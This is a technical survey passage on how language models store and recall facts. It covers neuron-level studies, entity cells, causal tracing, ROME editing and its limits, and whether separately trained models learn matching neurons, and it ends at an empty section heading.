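In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how Pythia 2.8B stores one kind of fact, the sport an athlete plays. They used 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football, and had the model complete prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%.

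The team at Google DeepMind first narrowed down where the lookup happens. For this task, they could separate it from the steps that gather the name's tokens and those that later carry the sport to the end of the prompt. That left feed-forward layers 2 to 6, which contain about 50,000 neurons. After some further simplification, these layers alone could identify the sport with 86% accuracy for athletes with two-token names.

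Neither a first name nor a surname is enough to identify an athlete. Michael Jordan plays basketball, but Michael Smith and Keith Jordan may not. The model has to combine "Michael" and "Jordan", and a single neuron can do that. If *m* is 1 when the first name is Michael, *j* is 1 when the surname is Jordan, and each is 0 otherwise, then ReLU(m + j − 1) is 1 only when both names are present. The simplest hypothesis was that many neurons each combine names this way for some set of athletes and then output all the facts the model has stored about them.

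In the third post of the series, Google DeepMind reports three tests of this hypothesis, all of which the hypothesis failed. If each neuron worked directly from the two names, no layer would depend on the results of another. But cutting the connections between layers made the model noticeably worse, so later layers build on the results of earlier ones.

For the second test, the researchers collected nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan. They fixed one neuron at a time at its average value and measured the effect on each fact. A neuron that recognised Jordan should have affected all nine. Instead, the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly unrelated to those that mattered for another. The only two facts with a moderate correlation were the year he entered the NBA draft and a year he played in the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years.

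The third test asked where the combining happens. The researchers compared activations for four names:

excess = Michael Jordan − Michael Smith − Keith Jordan + Keith Smith

If a neuron responds only to the full name, with activations of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the excess is 1. If it adds up evidence from the two halves of the name, with activations of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the excess is zero. Among neurons that directly affected the model's prediction of the sport, the neuron's nonlinear function typically produced only about 23% of the excess. The rest was already present in its input, so earlier neurons must have done most of the combining.

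The researchers did find one striking neuron, in layer 5. It was more active on a random baseball player than on a random athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Fixing its activation at its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron responds to baseball players in general, so it can't store each player's sport by itself. It partly amplifies information that earlier layers have supplied. On Wikipedia, it also responded to "External" in the heading "External Links".

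They next considered a two-stage scheme in which the first layers scramble each name into a nearly unique code, as a hash function does, and later layers look up the code. A pure version of this scheme would treat known and unknown names alike until the lookup. But in the model, known names produced larger outputs even in the early layers, and a probe could recover some information about the sport there. A weaker version may still be true, but the researchers found it very hard to test.

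After six or seven months of full-time work, they gave up on a complete explanation. They suspect there may be little to find. An athlete's name is almost no help in predicting their sport, so the model has to memorise each pairing, and nothing in training favours a tidy way of storing them. This is a reasonable guess, but the study covered only 1,500 facts with three possible answers, a small sample of what those 50,000 neurons do, and failing to find a simple scheme doesn't prove that none exists.

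### Entity cells

The best recent evidence that some neurons have a specific role in factual recall concerns people, places and works rather than single facts. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for "entity cells", neurons that respond to one entity whatever the text says about it. The title refers to an old debate in neuroscience about whether a single brain cell could represent a person's grandmother.

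Their search uses prompts that mention the same entity in different ways, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". It records each neuron's activation at the last token of the name and expresses it as *z*, the number of standard deviations above the neuron's average on 399 general prompts. The stability score is

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

A high score requires strong activations that vary little from prompt to prompt. If a neuron's values are 10 and 12, the mean is 11, the standard deviation is 1, and the score is 121. If another neuron's values are 20 and 4, the mean is higher, at 12, but the standard deviation is 8, so the score is only 18. The neuron with the highest score in the model becomes the candidate for that entity.

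The researchers applied this to 200 popular entities in seven models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and tested Qwen2.5-7B in the most detail. In that model, 99% of the candidates were in the first six of its 28 layers.

To test whether a cell matters, they multiplied its activation by negative numbers down to −3. For the cell associated with Barack Obama, this reduced a measure of the model's knowledge about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while the same measure for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 candidate cells, 131 passed a test that used this procedure and required a clear loss of knowledge about the right entity without general damage to the model. However, a negative multiplier reverses the cell's contribution rather than just removing it, which could push the model away from Obama even if the model doesn't normally need the cell.

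The second test worked in the other direction. The researchers replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and gave the placeholder the average activations of many entities. They then set one cell to a value typical of the missing entity, or to an exaggerated version of that value. The test covered 109 questions about the 131 entities, and the model could answer each question when it saw the real name. The researchers counted the model as correct if the first token of the right answer was among its top five predictions.

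The model recovered 63.3% of the answers with the neuron for the correct entity, and 1.8% with a neuron for a different entity or with the average activations alone. A single neuron worked for 41 of 79 entities, and adding more, up to five, helped with only one other.

For each entity, the researchers picked the best of nine strengths, some of them far outside the normal range. They acknowledge that this favours a positive result, but it can't explain most of the gap. If each of nine independent tries had a 1.8% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 15% of the time, well short of 63.3%. However, if a neuron works only at many times its usual activation, the experiment shows what it can make the model do without showing what the neuron normally does.

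Other models gave much weaker results. To pass the injection test in this table, the right cell must bring the answer's probability to at least 30% of its level with the real name, and clearly above its level in the controls.

| Model | Cells that passed the suppression test | Of these, passed the injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 of 200 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 of 200 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 of 200 | 12 |
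| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 of 200 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 of 200 | 5 |

The assistant version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top cell as the base model for 190 of the 200 entities, so further training left the cells largely unchanged. But the low numbers for Llama and Mistral mean that entity cells aren't a general feature of language models, or at least not one that this search can find.

All 200 entities are also popular. The first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B have about 114,000 neurons, far fewer than the people, places and works in its training text. The model may have a single neuron for Obama but represent a little-known mayor across many.

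### Does the score favour early layers?

Yona and colleagues describe the concentration in early layers as something they observed, not a result of the architecture. But the score may favour those layers. Its denominator measures how much the activation changes when the words before the name change. In the first few layers, attention has mixed in little information from those words, so the activation depends mostly on the name itself. A neuron in a later layer might respond just as reliably to Obama but score lower because its activation also reflects whether the text is about his origin or his role.

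The athlete study supports this concern. When the team at Google DeepMind removed all the text before an athlete's name, a probe could still identify the sport from the early layers fairly accurately. Representations that stay stable across contexts are therefore normal at that depth and don't require a special neuron.

Small samples make the problem worse. Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, and two values can be close by chance. A neuron with unremarkable values of 3.00 and 3.01 has a standard deviation of 0.005 and a score of about 1,800, far above the 121 in the earlier example. Among more than half a million neurons, such coincidences are bound to happen.

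Some cells on the published list may respond to a word rather than to an entity. The list places 16 candidates in the first layer, where context has had the least influence, and none of them passed the suppression test. Some entities also share a cell with another entity whose name ends in the same word, which is where the search reads the activations. Examples are Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, Troy and Helen of Troy, and Japan and the Empire of Japan.

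Other results are harder to explain that way. The search found the same cell for the FBI's initials and its full name, and for Paris in several scripts. Bias in the score also can't fully explain why the search found cells in early layers, since the same score found cells across a wider and deeper range of layers in the models outside the Qwen family. The suppression test complicates that comparison because, among other checks, a cell had to be in an early layer to pass. This requirement hardly affects Qwen2.5-7B, where only two candidates were in late layers, but it could lower the counts for models whose cells are deeper.

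A fairer search would compare each neuron only with others in its own layer, use many more prompts, and include invented names as a control. If invented names also had highly stable neurons in early layers, stability alone would be weak evidence that the model knows an entity.

### What an entity cell might store

The second row of the table of roles best describes the cells that pass both tests. Changing one of these cells affects what the model can recall about one entity and has little effect on what it recalls about others. Yona and colleagues therefore describe the cells as access points to facts that other parts of the model supply.

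This seems to conflict with the result for the nine facts about Michael Jordan, which depended on different neurons. But the two studies used different models, and fixing a neuron at its average is a much smaller change than reversing its sign. Running both tests on the same model and the same entities would show whether the results really conflict.

Recognising an entity and storing facts about it may also overlap. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained a model on random facts, each subject's embedding came to contain the sum of all its answers. The vector that the Obama cell writes could likewise carry some facts about him, along with a signal that the text is about him. Injecting the cell wouldn't show whether it does, because the model could answer correctly using facts from either that vector or later layers.

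One could test this by changing the vector so that the model names a different spouse but still gives the right birthplace and party. In an exploratory case, Yona and colleagues optimised a vector to do roughly this for Obama. But they added it to the activations at the cell's layer and left the cell's weights unchanged, so the experiment doesn't show that the cell stored the original answer.

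## How is a fact recalled, and does locating it show where to edit it?

If the neuron for an entity only gives access to facts, other parts of the model have to supply them. A competent model completes the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". Before the last layer, it has to join "Angela" to "Merkel", retrieve the link to German, and bring that information to "is", where it makes its prediction. Researchers have tried to find out which layers do this, partly because they want to change the answer.

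### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that repairs a damaged run one piece at a time:

1. Run the model normally and save the residual stream at every token and layer. Suppose "German" gets a probability of 60%.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Angela Merkel". The model can no longer tell whom the question is about, and "German" falls to 10%.
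3. Repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring one saved vector. If restoring the vector at "Merkel" after layer 15 brings "German" back to 35%, that vector's indirect effect is 25 percentage points, half of what the noise removed.

For 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 points on average. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject's name, after layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the outputs of feed-forward layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring vectors near the end of the prompt in the last layers also worked, as expected, because by then the model has nearly made its prediction.

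In a further test, they restored an early vector at the subject's last token but held the feed-forward layers there at their outputs from the noisy run. The restored vector then had little effect. The effect of restoring vectors from higher layers hardly depended on later feed-forward layers, so the middle ones must do something essential with the subject.

Tracing restores activations, so it shows where information about the answer passes, not which weights hold it. A single feed-forward layer also contributes too little to measure well, so researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers together, which makes the location less precise.

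Rewording a prompt can also change the layer a fact is traced to. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris to layer 16 with one wording, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. These are only a few examples, but they give reason to be wary of assigning a fact to one layer.

The pattern doesn't hold equally well in every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found it in GPT and Llama models, but early attention layers mattered more than feed-forward layers in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights and in a DeepSeek model built from Qwen. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) traced a larger Qwen model and found that the feed-forward layers were the main site, with a secondary contribution from early attention. It found the same main site in two diffusion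 models, which fill in masked words in any order instead of predicting the next one.

### Writing a new fact with ROME

Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store a given fact. They tested this by using Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to write new facts into a single layer. This is the same kind of edit that failed to make GPT-2 XL reverse its answer about Ottawa.

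ROME applies the key-value reading to a whole layer instead of single neurons. The key *k\** is the list of all the layer's neuron activations at the last token of the subject's name, and the value is the layer's entire output. A matrix *W* turns one into the other. To make the model answer "French" for Merkel, ROME takes three steps:

1. Record *k\** for "Angela Merkel", averaged over several random lead-ins so that it doesn't depend on one context.
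2. Search for an output *v\** that leads the model to answer "French", with a penalty for changing what it predicts after "Angela Merkel is a".
3. Change *W* so that it turns *k\** into *v\**, while disturbing other subjects as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) uᵀ / (u · k\*), where u = C⁻¹k\*

The matrix *C* measures how strongly the layer's neurons are active together on Wikipedia text, and its inverse gives less weight to activity that many subjects share. If another subject has activations *k*, the layer's output for that subject changes by (v\* − Wk\*) multiplied by (u · k) / (u · k\*). That ratio is 1 for Merkel, so the full change applies to her, while a subject with a ratio of 0.05 gets 5% of it.

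To evaluate the edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each fact with a false replacement, reworded prompts, and similar subjects that share the original answer. The table gives results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL.

| Method | New answer more likely than the old | The same, with reworded prompts | Similar subjects still favour the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
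| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method tested that applied the new fact to other wordings without changing facts about many similar subjects. Editing knowledge neurons did little better than leaving the model alone. On average, ROME's edits generalised best at the subject's last token and around layer 18, close to the peak that causal tracing had found. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that middle feed-forward layers store facts.

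### Three stages of recall

Tracing shows where restoring information helps, but not how the information gets from "Merkel" to "is". In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this route by stopping the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens. They blocked attention in a window of nine layers at a time for GPT-2 XL and five for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers.

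When Geva and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the effect in earlier layers. Based on these and further experiments, they describe three stages of recall.

First, the early feed-forward layers add related information to the model's representation of the subject. The researchers projected the vector at the subject's last token through the unembedding and took the top 50 tokens. By the upper layers, nearly half of these were distinctive words from Wikipedia passages about the subject, such as "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor" for Iron Man. In GPT-2 XL, the share was only 4.1% when they used the average embedding of the name's tokens instead. Switching off ten early feed-forward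 layers at the last-token position cut the share of related words by about 88%, whereas switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. A word that appears near a name on Wikipedia doesn't necessarily express a fact about the subject, so this measures associations more than knowledge.

Second, information about the relation reaches the last token. The vector at "is" now indicates that the prompt calls for a mother tongue.

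Third, attention heads in the upper layers use that information to extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector. For 68.2% of the prompts, the model's final answer was the top token in at least one attention layer's output at the last position. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention was selecting it rather than copying whatever ranked highest.

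The heads may also store some facts. In 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, a head's weights linked a token in the subject's name directly to the answer. This calculation is approximate because it uses the token's embedding instead of the enriched vector that the head receives. But the result fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models without feed-forward layers can still store facts.

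In the Merkel prompt, "mother tongue" comes before the name, so the vector at "Merkel" can already reflect which attribute the prompt asks for. In "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", the model has to process the name before the attribute appears.

### An answer from partial contributions

Attention doesn't always extract just the right attribute. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, calculated how much each part of Pythia 2.8B directly raises or lowers the scores of possible answers. They also separated what each attention head reads from the subject from what it reads from the relation. They found four kinds of contribution at the last token:

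- Subject heads read from the subject and promote its attributes, whether or not the question is about them. One still promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
- Relation heads read from the relation and promote many possible answers, such as a range of countries, with little regard to the subject.
- Mixed heads do both.
- Feed-forward layers promote many answers of the right type, without favouring the correct one.

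The correct answer wins because it is the only one that gets support from both sides. Here is how that could work for Merkel, with invented scores:

| Contribution | "German" | "Berlin" | "French" |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the subject | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| From the relation | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

Neither contribution alone would be enough to pick out "German", so a search for a single component that produces the answer could miss both. The 68.2% figure from Geva and colleagues has this limitation because it counts only cases where a single layer's output ranks the answer first.

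Chughtai and colleagues used a small, handwritten set of facts and examined other models only briefly. They suggest that this kind of recall explains why models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". It starts by enriching A and ends by extracting B, so it doesn't help the model get from B to A.

### Edits that work in the wrong layer

If causal tracing shows which layer stores a fact, editing that layer should work best. Meng and colleagues had compared tracing and editing only on average across facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared them one fact at a time, using 652 facts that GPT-J recalls correctly.

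Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that researchers usually edit, but edits within that range still worked on them. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of its edit was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success across the layers tested, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

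Those last two figures are weaker evidence than they seem. ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so most of the 94.7% probably comes from its failure in the last layer. That leaves very little variation for tracing to explain.

Other experiments by Hase and colleagues support this result. They tried four editing methods on five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. The choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Although much of the variation remained unexplained, adding the tracing results never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most useful when the edit closely resembled it, training the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name. Even then, ignoring the tracing results would have led to a better choice of layer.

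Later work on layer choice fits this. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that using one well-chosen layer for every fact works about as well as finding the best layer for each. Park and Jo found that the best layers for editing partly overlap with those that tracing identifies, so they chose layers by trying out edits.

Hase and colleagues don't conclude that tracing is useless. It correctly identified the subject's last token as an important position, and ROME works better there than at other tokens. They explain the mismatch between layers by saying that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable, but it removes the reason for using tracing to choose among them.

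### Which layers does one fact need?

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that must process the subject's name. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), each on 2,000 CounterFact prompts that the model had already answered correctly.

The first operation, called lock, finds where the necessary processing ends. It copies the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after a chosen layer into every higher layer, so the model stops processing the name there. The end point is the earliest layer at which the model still answers "German".

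The second operation, isolate, tests which of the earlier layers the model needs. It uses a similar prompt with a different answer, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". Each layer in a candidate set receives the output of the previous layer in the set, and the layers in between receive the activations for Gates. If the model still answers "German", it does not need Merkel's information in the layers in between.

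The search skips as many layers as it can at each step. For example, suppose locking the name shows that its processing is complete after layer 9. The search first sends Merkel's embeddings straight to later layers. When they go to layer 5, the model answers "English", but when they go to layer 4, it answers "German", so the search adds layer 4 to the set. From layer 4, the highest layer that works is layer 8. If locking the name after layer 8 also gives "German", the search ends with layers 4 and 8.

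Hochman and colleagues looked for backups by repeating the search without requiring it to finish by the original end point. In about four out of five cases, they found a second set of layers that also produced the answer.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average end point, main set | Layer 4.61 | Layer 7.97 |
| Average length of main set, counting the embeddings | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Main sets that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
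| Prompts with a different backup set | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average end point, backup set | Layer 13.93 | Layer 18.06 |
| Average length of backup set, counting the embeddings | 9.47 | 10.47 |

Retrieving a fact thus usually takes several layers, and the model finishes processing the subject's name early. The title's "non-contiguous" describes Qwen better than LLaMA, where two thirds of the main sets skip no layers and the average skip is 0.7 layers. Backup sets skip much more, averaging 6.46 layers in LLaMA and 10.4 in Qwen.

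The final vector at the name is necessary but often not enough. Replacing the name's vectors with those for Gates from the end point on made the model lose the right answer more than 99% of the time. But keeping Merkel's final vectors and using Gates's in all the earlier layers still made it fail on 44.5% of prompts in LLaMA and 56.1% in Qwen. Later tokens evidently also read from the name at intermediate layers, so recall is less orderly than the three-stage description.

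In each model, combining the first steps of the main set with later steps of the backup set still produced the answer for about a third of prompts.

The activations for Gates might have distorted the search, because they push the model towards "English". Hochman and colleagues repeated it, giving the skipped layers an earlier vector for Merkel instead. The main sets barely changed, but LLaMA's backup sets now ended at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93, so the depth of a backup depends partly on the method. The researchers also say it is unclear whether the model uses these backups when nobody intervenes. Their search tries only a small share of the possible combinations, so many more sets may work.

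They conclude that models store each fact across several layers. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because a layer, like a neuron, can be necessary to recall a fact without storing any of it. The operations also act on whole layers, so they don't separate attention from the feed-forward layer.

### Why editing and tracing can disagree

Hochman and colleagues use these results to explain the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found. If the model has to transform the subject's vector several times before it can answer, an edit can succeed by changing any of those transformations. For example, one layer might identify Merkel, a second might add that she is German, and a third might make her language easy for attention to extract. An edit to any of the three could lead the model to answer "French", even if only the second held the fact.

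This explanation is plausible, but the study includes no edits. One could test it by editing each fact in the layers in its minimal set and in the layers the set skips. If the explanation is right, edits should work better in the layers in the set.

It also can't be the whole explanation. In GPT-J, ROME worked well even at layer 25 of 28. If GPT-J finishes with the subject's name as early as the two newer models do, an edit at layer 25 comes too late to change a necessary step in retrieving the fact. It probably overwrites the result before attention reads it. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that an edit to one layer can override information that five or ten others have built up.

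### What a successful edit proves

A successful ROME edit shows that changing certain weights is enough to change the answer. If the edit still works when the prompt is reworded and doesn't change answers about similar subjects, it also shows that those weights can store a link between the subject and the new answer, but not that they stored the link to the old one.

A common check is to make the same kind of edit in random places and see whether it works less well. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows that this check can mislead. The study looked at truthfulness rather than single facts, in a model with 1,024 attention heads. A simple edit worked much better in 16 heads selected by a probe than in 16 random ones. But when the researchers optimised the edit separately for each set, the random heads often did just as well. The first comparison had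 therefore mostly shown that the simple edit suited the selected heads, rather than that those heads represent truthfulness. When the researchers edited one head at a time, five of 24 chosen at random could make the model about as truthful as fine-tuning could.

A successful edit doesn't prove that the old fact is gone, either. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited GPT-2 XL, LLaMA 3.2 and Qwen2.5 with ROME and with MEMIT, a successor that edits many facts at once across several layers. They then learned a mask, which sets a fixed pattern of weights in an edited layer to zero, that made the models prefer the original answers again. The mask removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the layer's weights.

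Holmov and colleagues tested the mask on edits it hadn't been trained on. The original answer became more likely than the new one in 68% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and method. Because the mask was the same for every fact, it can't have supplied the individual answers, so most of them must have survived in the model. Holmov and colleagues trace the effect to attention. The edited layer writes an unusually strong signal, and later layers attend to it so much that the original fact no longer reaches the output. When they applied the mask during editing, the success rate of the edits fell from 98% to 38%.

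An edited model can even return to its old answers without any change to its weights. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, trained 16 vectors to go in front of a prompt and steer an edited model back to its original answers. They trained the vectors on 1,000 edited facts and tested them on 1,000 others, using three models and five editing methods. The model's original top prediction returned for 80.07% of the test facts. They also found a prefix of ordinary text, which anyone could type, that recovered 49.0%.

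Some of these recoveries may come from edits that never worked, since 3% to 15% of edits failed, depending on the model and method. But failed edits can't account for most of the 80%. When developers use editing to remove personal information, the model may stop giving someone's address in reply to an ordinary question but still reveal it after the right prefix.

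## Do separately trained models learn the same neurons?

Almost every neuron described so far comes from a single trained model. Training starts from random weights, so a neuron for French or for Barack Obama could be an accident of one training run. If such neurons appear whenever someone trains a similar model, they are more likely to reflect something about the text, and findings about one model may apply to others. The universality hypothesis is the idea that separately trained networks learn the same features and mechanisms.

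To compare neurons across models, researchers have to match them by their activations rather than their numbers, because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping neuron 12 with neuron 300, along with their weights, gives a model that behaves identically.

### Matching neurons in five GPT-2 models

Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 medium models with the same architecture and training data. These conditions should make matches as likely as possible, so the share of matching neurons gives a rough upper limit for models that differ in more ways.

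The researchers took one model as the reference. For each of its neurons, they calculated the correlation with every neuron in each of the other four models over 100 million tokens, and kept the highest value from each model. This took about 39 billion correlations, which they computed from running totals to avoid storing the activations.

The highest of 98,304 correlations will usually be well above zero even if a neuron has no real counterpart. The researchers therefore subtracted the best match among randomly rotated directions, which they made by multiplying each layer's activations by a random matrix. The excess correlation of neuron *i* is

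excessᵢ = average over the four models of (maxⱼ ρᵢⱼ − maxⱼ ρ′ᵢⱼ)

Here ρᵢⱼ is the correlation with neuron *j* of the other model, and ρ′ᵢⱼ is the correlation with rotated direction *j*. Here are two imaginary neurons:

| | Model b | Model c | Model d | Model e | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron, best match | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| First neuron, best rotated match | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
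| Second neuron, best match | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Second neuron, best rotated match | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The excess is 0.60 for the first neuron and 0.30 for the second. The second neuron has a fairly close match in every model, but random directions also match it quite well.

Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) met this threshold. A neuron with a close match in one of the other models usually had one in all of them. Among universal neurons, the correlation with the best match was on average only 0.105 higher in the most similar model than in the least similar one.

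In GPT-2 small, 4.16% of neurons passed. Only 1.26% passed in Pythia-160M, the third case Gurnee and colleagues studied, although it has exactly as many neurons. They suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons, but this difference is evidence that size isn't the whole explanation. The two models differ in their training data, how they represent position, and whether training included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network.

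Models can represent the same things even if few of their neurons are universal. Suppose one model has a neuron for French and another for legal text, with independent activations of equal variance. A second model could have one neuron for the sum of those activations and one for their difference. Both pairs carry the same information, but no neuron in one model correlates with a neuron in the other by more than about 0.71. If a feature is spread evenly over 100 neurons, the best correlation may be only 0.1. This is one reason researchers also compare sparse autoencoder features between models.

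### Families of universal neurons

Gurnee and colleagues read many of the universal neurons' activations by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test uses a yes-or-no label, such as "this token contains a digit", and measures how much of a neuron's variance the label explains:

share explained = 1 − (average variance within the two groups) / (total variance)

Suppose a label applies to 10% of tokens. A neuron averages 5 on those tokens, with a variance of 4, and averages 0 on the rest, with a variance of 0.5. The average variance within the groups is 0.85 and the total variance is 3.1, so the label explains about 73% of the variance.

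Most of the neurons they could classify belong to a few families. The layer numbers in this table start from zero.

| Family | What activates the neuron | Usual location |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token | One word or part of a word | Layers 0 and 1 |
| Alphabet, a type of single-token neuron | A single letter and, more weakly, tokens that start with it | Not reported separately |
| Previous-token | Any token that follows a certain kind of token, such as one with a comma | Layers 4 to 6 |
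| Position | The token's place in the text, whatever the token is | Layers 0 to 2 |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals or verb forms | All depths |
| Topic | Medical text, places in Canada, or text that isn't in English | Not reported |

Alphabet neurons exist for 18 of the 26 letters. Some single-token neurons also respond differently to "an" when it is a word, when it starts "anagram" and when it falls inside "gigantism". The embedding table could in principle hold this information, so these neurons may give the model extra room for facts about tokens. Topic neurons are hard to test with automatic labels, and the researchers expect they missed many.

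Universal neurons also differ statistically from other neurons. The input to a universal neuron's nonlinear function is usually negative and occasionally very high, so the neuron is rarely active. For other neurons, this input roughly follows a bell curve. Universal neurons tend to have large weights, which suggests that they are useful. A neuron that responds to one rare property would have this profile, but so would one that responds to three unrelated rare properties.

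Many universal neurons have near duplicates within the same model. GPT-2 medium, for example, has 105 neurons for the marker that begins a text. Very few of the duplicates have the same weights, possibly because they agree on common text but have different rare meanings. Correlation would hardly detect this difference. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 5 on the same 1% of tokens, and each also has an activation of 5 on a different 0.01%. Their correlation is still 0.99. The same limitation applies to matches between models, so a universal neuron can have rare meanings that its counterparts lack.

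### When universal neurons appear

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five GPT-2 small models through training. They used 5 million tokens and compared the reference model with one other model at a time, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier 4.16%.

| Training steps so far | Share with an excess above 0.4 | Share above 0.5 | Share above 0.6 |
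|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Moving the threshold by 0.1 roughly doubles or halves the number of universal neurons, and the data give no particular reason to choose 0.5. The change over time is much smaller. More than 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at later ones, and in the last two layers more than 90% were. However, the first checkpoint came a quarter of the way through training, when most of these neurons already existed.

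Nandan and colleagues also set the universal neurons to zero, which changed the model's predictions substantially, with by far the largest effect in the first layer. They report that zeroing all the non-universal neurons had little effect. This is hard to believe, because it would mean that GPT-2 small makes nearly the same predictions with about 95% of its feed-forward neurons switched off. The comparison needs a control group with the same number of neurons.

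### Rosetta Neurons in larger models

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) extended the search to much larger models and to different model families. It defines Rosetta Neurons as mutual nearest neighbours, meaning that a neuron in model A and a neuron in model B form a pair if each has its highest correlation with the other. This definition doesn't require a similarity threshold, so paired neurons can still be not very similar.

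The researchers compared models of similar size from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families on about 10 million tokens. These families split text into tokens differently. If one model splits "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness" and another splits it into "unhapp" and "iness", their tokens line up only at the start and end of the word. They therefore averaged each neuron's activations over the whole word before comparing neurons.

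The number of pairs grew with model size according to a power law:

pairs = c × N^α

Here *N* is the average number of neurons in the two models, *c* is a constant, and the exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. The models ranged from roughly 100 million to 30 billion weights, and from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a 50-fold range in neuron count. With an exponent of 0.6, 50 times as many neurons gives 50^0.6, or about 10 times as many pairs, so the share of neurons with a match falls to about a fifth of its original value. It would fall to 14% with an exponent of 0.5, and to 31% with 0.7.

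The fits look close, with R² around 0.99, but some of the curves have only three points, which can lie near a straight line by chance. The larger models in a family may also have been trained on a different amount of text than the smaller ones. Dravid and colleagues checked this with pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, each trained on 300 billion tokens.

| Weights in each model | Neurons in each model | Pairs before training | Pairs after training | Share of neurons matched |
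|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 51 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 101 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 143 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 97 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 106 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The exponent is 0.68, within the range for the larger models. It settled after about 50 billion tokens, a sixth of the way through, which fits the small changes that Nandan and colleagues saw later in training. The table also shows that the share of neurons counted as common to both models depends heavily on the definition. Gurnee and colleagues classed 1.26% of the neurons in Pythia-160M as universal, whereas 8.6% have a mutual nearest neighbour in a second model of the same size.

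### Could the matches be chance?

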